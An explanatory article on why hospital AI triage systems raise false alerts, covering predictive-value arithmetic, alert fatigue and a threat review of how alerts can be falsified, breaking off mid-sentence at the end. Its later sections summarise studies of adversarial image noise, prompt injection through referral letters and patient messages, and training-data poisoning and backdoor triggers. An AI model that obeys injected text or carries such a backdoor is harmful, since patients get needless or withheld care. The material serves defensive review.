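# False alerts from AI triage systems in hospitals: manipulation, shared vendors and validation

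## What hospital alert systems do and why many alerts are false

Hospital alert systems are programs that check patient records, medical images, monitor signals or network logs and notify staff when something seems to need urgent attention. Many contain a triage model, software that ranks or labels cases by urgency, much as a triage nurse sorts people arriving at an emergency department. Some triage models are points tables that a nurse could add up on paper. Others use machine learning, in which a computer works out the rules from past patients' records. All alert systems raise false alerts, meaning alerts for a condition or threat that is absent. In many of the systems researchers have measured, false alerts outnumber real ones. Bad software causes some false alerts. Many others occur because the systems search for rare events among many patients, and a better model reduces these but does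 not eliminate them.

On general wards the usual triage model is a deterioration score, which estimates how likely a patient is to become much sicker soon. Hospitals across NHS England use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a points table for vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. It leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and it produces many false positives, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a newer score, eCARTv5, which adds laboratory values, demographics and staff documentation to the vital signs and predicts transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores over 362,926 patient encounters. eCART performed best, but the original NEWS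 points table beat the two other AI scores, so extra data and machine learning do not guarantee a better score.

A sepsis score does the same job only for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment matters. Both kinds of score usually alert the patient's nurse, the doctor on duty or a rapid-response team, which goes to any ward where a patient urgently needs help.

Image triage software analyses each scan as it arrives and, if it finds signs of (say) bleeding in the brain, moves that scan up the radiologist's reading list. A false alert pushes other scans down the list and delays them. In intensive care, bedside monitors already raise far too many alarms, so the triage model filters them. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, built a model that keeps an alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review. In the dataset they used, 71% of the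 alarms for one dangerous heart rhythm were false. Language models can sort free text, such as patients' messages or the notes taken on arrival, and Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes hospital systems that can reorder an emergency queue with little human input. A hospital's security staff may use similar models to sort warnings of computer intrusions.

### The path of one alert

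For example, a ward patient might be in a hospital that uses the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the electronic health record software that Epic sells.

An alert starts with vital signs that nurses type in, readings that devices send and blood results from the laboratory. Bedside staff, the engineers who maintain the devices and the IT department that connects them control this step. The model then turns the data into a score. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A higher score means higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Epic controls the formula, though a hospital can have it reweighted to fit its own patients.

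The hospital sets the threshold, which is the score above which the model raises an alert. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation of version 2, and each health system then chooses its own threshold after testing the model locally. A hospital can also choose not to use the score. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) reports that NewYork-Presbyterian was considering whether Epic's score should trigger alerts in its hospitals, where simpler rule-based criteria already did.

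The system then sends a message. The hospital's informatics staff decide who receives it and what form it takes, such as a page, a coloured flag on the emergency department's tracking board or a pop-up that interrupts the user. At the Mayo Clinic, a subcommittee governs requests for new interruptive alerts, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025).

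Escalation means passing an alert to a person or system that will act on it. Confirmation should follow, with a nurse or doctor examining the patient and judging whether the alert is real. Clinicians do not always take this step. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that a Johns Hopkins sepsis tool raised alerts on nearly 32,000 cases over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of them and confirmed 38% as sepsis.

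The last step is action, which a hospital protocol often dictates. Scientific American's article describes a case involving Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. A sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing and that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. He refused, the charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and a physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Whether or not she had sepsis, the protocol had turned the flag into an order before anyone finished examining her. Confirmation and action are formally separate steps controlled by different people, but in a busy department they can merge.

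### How a good model produces mostly false alerts

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who trigger no alert. A nurse who receives an alert needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are real.

Suppose a hospital runs a deterioration score on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are deteriorating, and the score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It raises alerts for 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients (80%) and misses 4. It also raises false alerts for 98 of the 980 stable patients (10%). Only 16 of the 114 alerts are true, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 14%, even though the score classifies 90% of stable patients correctly.

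With $p$ for the share of patients who have the condition, the general formula is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

The table varies the example. All of its figures are hypothetical.

| Case | Deteriorating, per 1,000 | True alerts | Missed patients | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example (sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%) | 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
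| Same model, rarer condition | 5 | 4 | 1 | about 100 | 4% |
| Same model, commoner condition | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| Higher threshold (sensitivity 60%, specificity 97%) | 20 | 12 | 8 | about 29 | 29% |
| Lower threshold (sensitivity 95%, specificity 75%) | 20 | 19 | 1 | 245 | 7% |

So many alerts are false mainly because the condition is rare. When it falls from 20 patients per 1,000 to 5, true alerts drop from 16 to 4, but the number of false alerts barely changes because almost all patients are stable in both cases. The same software can therefore seem acceptable in an intensive care unit and useless on a quiet ward. In the starting example, specificity would have to reach 98.4% for half the alerts to be true, with sensitivity unchanged.

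Measured results are close to this calculation. Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model had a PPV of 14.5% at the recommended threshold, with sepsis in 3.3% of hospitalizations. In computer security, the share of alerts that are true can be far smaller. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large operation were linked to a true attack.

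Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more patients, and lowering it does the opposite. In the table, the higher threshold removes about 70% of the false alerts but doubles the number of missed patients, from 4 to 8. The lower one catches 19 of the 20 patients but produces 245 false alerts. Which is better depends on how harmful it is to miss a patient and how many alerts the staff can answer. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* shows formally that a threshold chosen from the model's predictions alone is suboptimal when the capacity to respond is limited. A hospital with two rapid-response nurses on duty at night may need a different threshold from one with ten, even if the patients and the software are identical.

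Besides the threshold, hospitals can adjust the refractory period, the time after an alert during which further high scores trigger nothing. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, a study of a score for children in intensive care, plots alerts per patient-day against the share of emergencies caught for several refractory periods. Alarm burden also depends on how long a reading must stay abnormal and how the software filters out noise, so it is not a fixed property of the device, as the review *From perception to response* notes.

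The rule that triggers an alarm affects both how often it goes off and how often it is useful. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compared three kinds of alarm using data from 526 acutely ill patients receiving hospital care at home. Alarms with fixed limits for heart rate, breathing rate and falls went off about three times a day per patient, with a PPV of 7% for events that changed the patient's care. A machine-learning alarm went off about once every 31 hours, with a PPV of 18%. NEWS went off about once every eight days and had the highest PPV, 25%, which still means three unhelpful alarms for each useful one.

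Vendors and researchers often lead with another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a random real case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC covers all possible thresholds at once and does not depend directly on how common the condition is. This makes it useful for comparing models, but a buyer who sees only an AUROC cannot work out how many false alerts to staff for. Epic's second sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 in the same patient-level analysis that gave the PPV of 14.5%. In the home-care study, the machine-learning alarm had a higher AUROC than NEWS (0.656 against 0.578) but a lower PPV, although the AUROCs and PPVs were for different outcomes.

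### Three causes of a false alert

The 98 false alerts in the example are ordinary errors. The equipment works and nobody has interfered with it, but some stable patients have readings like those of deteriorating ones. Such errors can also increase without any change to the software. At the Mayo Clinic, alerts about missing infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, and a technical group found no faulty logic or recent change to the program. The clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the alerts were also interrupting bedside nurses who did not consider them part of their job. The same problem occurred on a larger scale with sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during COVID-19 and found that their volume rose 43% while the number of inpatients fell,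 according to EHRIntelligence's *EHR Sepsis Alert Volume Raises Clinician Burden Concerns*. Some of the extra alerts may have been real, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis.

A technical fault is a breakdown somewhere along the path, such as a sensor slipping off a finger, a device drifting out of calibration, or a laboratory result landing in the wrong field. Some models guard against bad input by giving no score. The developers of COMPOSER, a sepsis model from San Diego, told Physician's Weekly that it labelled 20% of non-septic episodes "indeterminate" and cut false alarms by 75% to 85%. By the developers' own figures, it also gave that label to 8% of septic patients, so this safeguard leaves some patients with sepsis without a score.

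Manipulation means that someone has deliberately altered the data, the model or the message. An integrity compromise is an intrusion that changes a system's output rather than stealing its data or stopping it.

A nurse who sees a heart rate of 150 on the screen cannot tell from the number whether the patient's heart is racing, the sensor is loose or someone has changed the reading in transit. The obvious check is to compare the electrical trace from the chest with the pulse at the fingertip, since both should show a racing heart. A disagreement suggests a false reading, but a loose sensor and a falsified signal both produce one, so comparing the signals does not distinguish a fault from an attack. If an attacker alters both signals consistently, there is no disagreement to detect.

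Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026) tested this in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*. They inserted falsified segments into 627 real intensive-care recordings, so they knew the true signal in every case. When old data replaced both signals at once, detection was no better than chance (AUROC 0.49 to 0.55). A classifier trained on labelled examples separated attacks well but almost never recognised genuine medical events, so using it to decide which alarms to believe would be dangerous. The study simulated attacks on stored recordings with only two signals and did not measure how often real attacks occur. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins describe real attacks as uncommon.

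A nurse who suspects error or a loose sensor before sabotage will therefore nearly always be right. The PPV arithmetic also applies to any detector of falsified readings, so if attacks are very rare, most of its warnings will be false too. The immediate response to an odd alert is to look at the patient, whatever the cause. The follow-up depends on the cause. Ordinary error calls for a new threshold or a better model, a fault calls for an engineer, and manipulation calls for the security team. A bedside nurse has no way of knowing whom to call.

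### Alert fatigue and the cost of a false alert

Alert fatigue is staff responding less, or later, because too many alerts are false. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* examined it in pop-ups that appear when doctors prescribe drugs. In a survey, 76% of the physicians called the alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the volume and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers then removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, and found no significant change in prescribing. The simplest explanation is that doctors had long since stopped taking in those alerts, though the alerts may never have contained anything worth acting on.

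That ambiguity runs through the literature. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. Most counted alerts, or the share that staff accept or override. But an override may be a sensible response to a badly timed alert. Mayo Clinic staff overrode the eight most frequent stable alerts about 95% of the time. An expert panel investigating the reasons found, for example, that a reminder to verify a patient's home medicines fired whenever a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Ray and colleagues recommend a stricter test, which is a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline. Neither the survey nor the override data meets that test, but the behaviour they describe is still worrying. *Wearable Electronic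 Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review in which 30 of 48 studies on alerting reported mainly negative effects, includes cases where staff deliberately disabled alarms, which also prevents those alarms from warning of real emergencies.

The time clinicians spend on alerts is the easiest burden for hospitals to measure. Clinicians at Valley Children's, a hospital in California, were spending more than 140 hours a month on alerts before it cut the volume by more than half, according to the Children's Hospital Association's *How one hospital reduced EMR alerts by 52%* (2026). *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive inpatient alerts a month took about 71 hours of effort, or under five seconds each.

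Alerts that send someone to a bedside take much more staff time. Assuming each check takes ten minutes, the 98 false alerts in the 1,000-patient example would use up about 16 hours of nursing time that would otherwise go to other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He said hospital policy requires staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools and that care teams still make the decisions.

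False alerts can also lead to unneeded treatment. Shamim Nemati, one of COMPOSER's developers, says false sepsis alerts cause inappropriate antibiotic use, and Hart's patient nearly received fluids that could have harmed her. But a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 19,580 patients linked sepsis alert systems in emergency departments to 19% fewer deaths, according to the American Organization for Nursing Leadership's *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes, study finds*. The meta-analysis also described false alarms and overprescribed antibiotics as risks. Turning off every alert with a low PPV would probably lose some of the benefit, so hospitals have to decide how many false alerts to accept for each real one.

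## Finding where a clinical alert can be falsified

A threat review is a structured search for the places where someone could make a triage model raise a false alert or miss a real emergency. A hospital can do one before it buys a model and repeat it whenever the model gets a new data source. Reviewers first list every source the model reads, down to the individual field, and everything that can change the model itself, such as its training data, its threshold and the vendor's updates. For each item, they ask who can write to it, what check would stop a false value, and what a false value would do if it got through.

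In a ward deterioration score, for example, any nurse, student or agency worker logged in at a ward terminal can enter the breathing rate. The software rejects 280 but accepts 28 for a patient who is breathing 18 times a minute. The score rises, and a rapid-response nurse goes to the bed and discovers the error by counting the patient's breaths. The harm is small and affects one patient. Reviewers might also find that a shared administrator account can change the alert threshold for every ward without anyone being notified. That belongs at the top of their list of weaknesses, even though exploiting it takes no knowledge of machine learning.

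The table shows how the first pass might look in a hypothetical hospital.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Usual check | Reach of a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and device feeds | People at the bedside, device engineers, an intruder on the device network | Range limits, comparison with a second signal | One patient, or every patient whose monitor uses the same gateway |
| Record fields | Clinical staff, billing coders, connected clinics | Logins, field formats, access logs | One patient now, and later patients if the record becomes training data |
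| Images | Scanner staff, archive administrators, an intruder between scanner and model | The radiologist's own reading | One patient, plus the patients whose scans move down the list |
| Free text | Patients, relatives, referring clinics, staff | Often none | One patient, or everyone if the text is the model's standing instructions |
| Training and feedback data | Everyone who writes to the record, data analysts, the vendor | Data-quality filters | All future patients, or those who carry a trigger |
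| Thresholds and settings | Administrators, the vendor | Change approval | Every patient at once |

Reviewers should note false alerts and missed cases separately for each entry point, because their harms and remedies differ. Researchers often report the two together. Reviewers should also note how much access an attacker would need, because published success rates depend heavily on it.

### Device readings and record fields

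A false reading can enter at the sensor, in the monitor, in the gateway software that collects data from many monitors, or in the link to the patient's record. The further along it enters, the more patients it can affect. The usual check is to compare two signals, but the simulated replay attacks on intensive-care recordings showed that this fails when both signals are false in the same way. Reviewers should therefore find out whether the two signals pass through the same gateway, where one intruder could alter both.

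Record fields such as diagnoses and prescriptions change more slowly, and many more people can edit them. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) tested how far small, plausible edits to these fields can upset a ranking of patients by urgency. The study used the records of 77,809 patients from a university medical centre and attacked four models that predict how soon a patient will develop acute kidney injury. The simulated attacker could only submit a record, read the prediction and try again with a diagnosis or drug code added, removed or replaced. Any new code had to be medically related to one already in the record, and software rejected edits that took the record too far from the original.

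Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues measured the attack's effect with the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a fully reversed ranking scores 0. On 3,549 test patients, the attack cut the CoxCC model's index from 0.71 to 0.08, so the model nearly always put the less urgent patient first. The other three models also ended below 0.1. Random edits lowered CoxCC's index only to 0.64.

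The attack made patients with no recorded kidney injury look urgent and patients who did develop the condition look safe. Edits to the first group alone, which produce false alarms, took CoxCC's index to 0.31.

These numbers are for an extremely well-informed attacker. The software could edit every patient's record, and it used their true outcomes to decide which way to push each prediction. Nobody knows those outcomes at triage, although an experienced clinician could guess many of them. Most of the fall also came from swapping the two groups. Among patients who developed kidney injury, CoxCC's index dropped only from 0.55 to 0.46.

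For a threat review, the pattern of the edits is probably more useful than the headline figure. The edits clustered in the patient's most recent visit, and the diagnosis the software added most often was a heart attack, in 12.4% of attacks on the model. A hospital can run the same kind of analysis on its own model to learn which fields move the score most, then monitor changes to those fields. Some of the strongest edits may be easy to catch. For example, a doctor who sees a new heart attack code in a record with no chest pain, blood test or heart tracing will wonder where the code came from.

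### Images

Attacks on medical images have a longer history. In a 2019 policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues showed a photograph of a benign mole that a model had classified as benign with more than 99% confidence. After they added calculated noise too faint to see, the model raised a false alarm, classifying the mole as malignant with 100% confidence. They had successfully attacked three accurate medical image classifiers this way, and they noted that merely rotating an image to a particular angle can also fool a model.

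A newer preprint, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026), found the same weakness in a small test. Gabriel and Yusuf trained a common type of image model to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal, then altered 150 test images by at most 2.1% of the brightness range per pixel. The method uses the model's internal calculations, so a real attacker would need a copy of the model or a good imitation. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. The model labelled 24 of the 50 normal patients as having pneumonia. It also labelled 13 of the 50 COVID-19 patients as having other pneumonia, a wrong diagnosis that would still mark them as ill. The attack did not cause all 24 errors among normal patients, because the model had already misread 11 of these patients on clean images, perhaps because it was trained on only 600 images.

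One defence, blurring the images, lowered accuracy to 34.7%. Another, taking a majority vote over several slightly shifted or flipped copies of each image, restored accuracy to 72.7%.

Whether a change to an image fools a model depends much more on the change's pattern than its size, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that the patterns that fool a model have almost no chance of arising by accident. Gabriel and Yusuf therefore seem to go too far in suggesting that clinical models may already be failing this way without an attacker, because ordinary image compression and scanner differences introduce changes of similar size. A hospital should still test its model on compressed images and images from different scanners, but the model's accuracy under attack does not predict its accuracy on those images.

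A radiologist who opens a normal scan altered with invisible noise still sees a normal scan and corrects the false alert, though it has wasted a place at the front of the reading list. An attack that changes what the radiologist sees is more serious, because the radiologist may then confirm the false alert. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of attack on mammograms at the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers trained a diagnostic model on most of a set of 4,346 images from 1,284 women and kept about a tenth for the test. Image-generating software then inserted cancerous-looking tissue into healthy test images and removed tumours from others. Of the 319 healthy images the model had correctly cleared, it called 209 (65.5%) cancer after they were altered. Of the 44 cancers it had correctly detected, it missed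 42 (95.5%) after the software removed the tumour.

Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to spot the fakes in a mixture of real and altered images. They caught between 29% and 71% of them. Zhou and colleagues also gave them a short training session with real and fake versions side by side. Afterwards, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real images.

The test conditions differed from a normal working day. The images had reduced resolution, which may have made the fakes harder to spot. But half the images were fake, and the readers only had to judge whether each one was real, which may have made the fakes easier to spot. A radiologist reading a morning's mammograms expects no fakes and is looking for cancer. If radiologists were asked to watch for altered images, nearly every image they questioned would be genuine, because altered images are rare.

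Finlayson and colleagues propose a check that does not rely on visual inspection. The scanner computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the image file, at the moment of capture. If the file that reaches the model has a different fingerprint, it was changed after capture. The same method works for laboratory results and monitor data. It requires IT systems that can store the fingerprints securely, and it cannot detect falsification before capture, such as a camera held at a misleading angle or a sensor on the wrong patient.

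### Free text read by a language model

Free text is often the entry point open to the most people. Patients write portal messages, relatives describe symptoms, other clinics send referral letters, and a language model that sorts this material by urgency reads all of it. Prompt injection happens when the model treats some of that text as an instruction. For example, a referral letter might contain a sentence addressed to the software instead of the doctor. Ordinary programs keep instructions and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text, and no field format can reliably separate them. A false statement can also mislead the model, even if the text contains no instruction.

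*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared the advice that GPT-4 and several open models gave on real patient notes under normal and malicious instructions. Under malicious instructions, GPT-4 recommended CT scans for 90% of patients, up from 49%, and MRI scans for 89%, up from about 25%. It recommended dangerous drug combinations for 81% of patients, up from 0.5%, and COVID-19 vaccination for 4%, down from 100%.

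None of these tasks was triage, but the extra scans resemble false alarms, since they send patients for urgent attention they do not need, and the missing vaccinations resemble missed cases. PMC-Llama was the most resistant model, but this is not very reassuring, because Yang and colleagues traced its resistance to a poor general ability to follow instructions.

The attacker in this experiment had strong access, because Yang and colleagues wrote the malicious text into the model's instructions. In a hospital, the vendor, the staff who maintain the prompt template, or an intruder who has reached it would have that access. A patient who hides a sentence in a portal message has much less. The experiment shows how badly a model behaves once it follows malicious text, but not how often it would follow text buried in a patient's message. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages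 are no guide to a current product. A threat review should put the prompt template under change control and separately test messages from outside as untrusted input.

That test needs a baseline, because innocent differences in wording also change the output. Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 clinical cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English, and gave them to two language models. One of the models, Llama 3.1, was right in 80% of the standard English cases, 65% of the Pidgin cases and 60% of the Yoruba-inflected cases. It diagnosed one healthy patient with pneumonia in both the Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected versions. The size of the effect is uncertain, because with only 20 cases the drop from 80% to 65% is a difference of three patients. But a security team that sees a model change its answer after a rewording cannot assume that someone intended the change.

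### Training and feedback data

Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. The model later gives wrong outputs for patients the attacker may never have met. The most worrying form is a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Ordinary accuracy tests miss it because the test data does not contain the trigger.

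In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021), Joe, Mehra and colleagues built backdoors into three types of model that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die. Their data covered 21,139 patients, each with 17 measurements, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, over 48 hours. The simulated attacker, who knew nothing about the models, added a faint pattern to the measurements of up to 5% of the training patients and changed those patients' recorded outcomes. When the same pattern appeared in a test patient's readings, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time on average. On unaltered patients, they did about as well as models trained on clean data.

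The main experiment produced false alarms by making low-risk patients look likely to die. Joe and colleagues report similar success in the other direction, which would hide patients who are dying.

The pattern was hard to notice because it followed the way each measurement normally changes over time. Its Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for normal variation, was 2 for each measurement, compared with an average of 6.9 for random noise. A simple filter for implausible values would probably let it through.

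The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the live readings of the patient who is to trigger the alert. If reviewers can establish that no single person or account reaches both, that separation is a real obstacle. Some false outcomes are also easier to expose than others. A false record of death is fairly easy to expose because other records show whether the patient went home, but a false record of sepsis is harder because clinicians often disagree about who had it.

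Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour for everyone, without a trigger. Yang and colleagues did this to language models through fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a model to a particular task. After fine-tuning on poisoned answers, GPT-4 recommended CT scans for 89% of patients, compared with 58% after fine-tuning on clean ones. Vaccine recommendations fell to 2%, compared with nearly 100%. So this attack, too, produced both unneeded and withheld care. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on three standard sets of medical exam and research questions, so finding the problem would have required a direct test on the affected task rather than a vendor's benchmark results.

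More people can usually write to training data than a hospital expects. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 threat analysis by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, names radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators, all of whom add data in their ordinary work. Anything in the patient record may also become training data at the next update, so false data from any of the entry points above can eventually reach the training data. Poisoning at a vendor would happen before the hospital received the model.

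Staff feedback is an easily overlooked way to falsify alerts. If a hospital retrains its sepsis model on nurses' ratings of whether each alert was useful, anyone who can submit a rating can add to the training data. This can go wrong even without an attacker. Staff with alert fatigue may dismiss real alerts along with false ones, and the model would learn to rank similar patients lower.

### Whether 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough

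Abtahi and colleagues state that an attacker can compromise a health care model with 100 to 500 poisoned samples, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, and that this number does not depend on the size of the dataset. If that is right, a hospital network with a million images is no safer than a clinic with ten thousand, even though 250 poisoned samples would make up only 0.025% of the network's data.

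Their evidence comes from 41 published studies, and they did not attack any clinical system themselves. The table that supports the claim assigns each result a medical use, such as radiology or clinical documentation, but most of the underlying experiments used standard language datasets, collections of everyday photographs, or simulations. The table's two imaging rows cite papers from 2018 and 2019 (an appendix lists more), and only one of them mentions medical images. So "health care" in the claim mostly refers to where the model might be used, and much less often to what the researchers tested.

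The main evidence that dataset size is irrelevant comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, as is normal. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, then produce nonsense.

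The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their proportion. This undermines the intuition that a large dataset dilutes poison until it is harmless.

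It is unclear how far this result carries over to a triage model. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could aim for, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data. They also did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. A hospital that buys a language model receives it after these later stages of training.

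Many triage models learn from tables of vital signs and laboratory results and are not language models. A trigger in such data has to sit among values that vary naturally and are often missing. In the closest comparison, Joe and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 5% of their training data, or at most about 200 to 1,000 patients, which is roughly the range Abtahi and colleagues give. But the attack worked better as the poisoned share grew, and Joe and colleagues never varied the size of the dataset, so their experiment cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned records was responsible. A points table such as NEWS2 does not learn from the hospital's data, so poisoned records cannot change it.

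Yang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In their fine-tuning experiments, the attack grew stronger as the poisoned share of the data rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at around 75%. They conclude that such an attack needs a substantial number of poisoned samples. The difference is probably due to the trigger. A rare phrase appears in no clean example, so the clean data never contradicts the hidden rule, however much of it there is. But an attacker who wants to change the model's advice for all patients needs enough poisoned samples to outweigh all the clean examples of the same task.

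So the claim is plausible for a language model with a rare trigger, but unproven for the scores and image models that raise most hospital alerts. It is still a sensible planning assumption. A hospital that trains or fine-tunes its own model should ask who could add a few hundred records without anyone noticing, and should not assume that having millions of other records protects it. It should not cite the figure as the number of records needed to attack its sepsis score, because nobody has measured that.

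### Thresholds and settings

Changing a setting is the simplest way to falsify alerts, and it leaves the patient's data and the model untouched. Lowering the alert threshold causes more false alerts, and raising it causes more missed cases. If the refractory period is removed, a nurse can be paged every 15 minutes for one high score. Redirecting alerts to an unused pager means nobody responds to them.

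Security research on clinical models offers little evidence about attacks that change alert thresholds. Abtahi and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter deployed systems, and the experiments on records, images and training data did not change the thresholds. There is therefore no success rate to quote for this attack, but one is hardly needed because anyone with the right password succeeds every time.

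The checks are ordinary ones from IT management. A second person approves each change, the system notifies the clinical owner, and an automatic job compares the live settings with the approved ones every day. Fingerprints like those Finlayson and colleagues propose for images can also cover the model file and the prompt template. The approved copy should be stored where the model's administrators cannot edit it, because otherwise one stolen account can change both the live and approved versions.

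### Motives and documented attacks

Money is the most familiar motive. Finlayson and colleagues describe how American health care providers already shape their records to influence insurers' decisions. Some commit fraud by billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. In a less clear-cut case, the Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to submit codes for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the code for the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse payment for the latter. Nobody in these cases means to attack a triage model, but these practices still affect any model that reads diagnosis codes or learns from them, because exaggerated severity in a record looks like urgency.

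People may also falsify data for sympathetic reasons. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and types phrases chosen to get the prescription past an insurer's risk model. A nurse or relative who thinks a patient has waited too long could be tempted to do something similar to move the patient up an emergency queue. This would create a false alert for one patient and make others wait longer.

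The motives in Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios include sabotage, harm to a particular group of patients, and damage to a competitor. In one scenario, someone pays several hundred people to give doctors scripted medical histories until the false records reach the training data. One possible culprit is an insurer that wants biased triage to reduce the claims it pays, which would cause missed cases rather than false alerts. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in this scenario as low and say it has no precedent.

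Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. Seven years later, Abtahi and colleagues described all eight of their scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". The other experiments on clinical models used stored data or test images. None of this work documents a real case in which someone falsified a hospital model's alerts by manipulating its inputs or training data.

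That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed security experiments and did not search hospital incident reports. They estimate that a hospital would typically take 6 to 12 months to notice a poisoned model, and possibly years, because the errors would look like ordinary bias or drift. Privacy rules make it harder to compare patients across institutions and spot a pattern. They present these as expert judgements. They also write that such an attack is only a matter of time, but their analysis contains no incident data for estimating a rate.

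A hospital therefore cannot rank its entry points by how often attackers use them, but it can rank them by how many people have access to each, how many patients a false value would reach, and how soon someone at the bedside would notice. By these criteria, the shared administrator account ranks well above invisible noise added to an X-ray.

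## Keeping the check on an alert independent of the alert

Whether someone at the bedside notices a false value depends on what they look at. A nurse who checks a deterioration alert by opening the patient's chart sees the same mistyped breathing rate of 28 that triggered it. A second triage model that reads the chart gets the same number. Both confirm the alert, so the doctor on duty appears to have three separate opinions, all based on one typing error. A check can also fail when the data is correct, if the person or model doing it knows the first verdict and is biased towards it.

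### What a second check adds

In the hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, the deterioration score raised 114 alerts, of which 16 were real (14%). If a second check has the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%) as the score, and its errors are independent of the score's, it will confirm about 13 of the 16 real alerts and about 10 of the 98 false ones. About 57% of the confirmed alerts would then be real.

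Odds make it easier to see why. The odds of an alert being real are the number of real cases divided by the number of non-cases. A check's likelihood ratio is the share of real cases it confirms divided by the share of non-cases it confirms, in this example 80% ÷ 10% = 8. Each independent check that says yes multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

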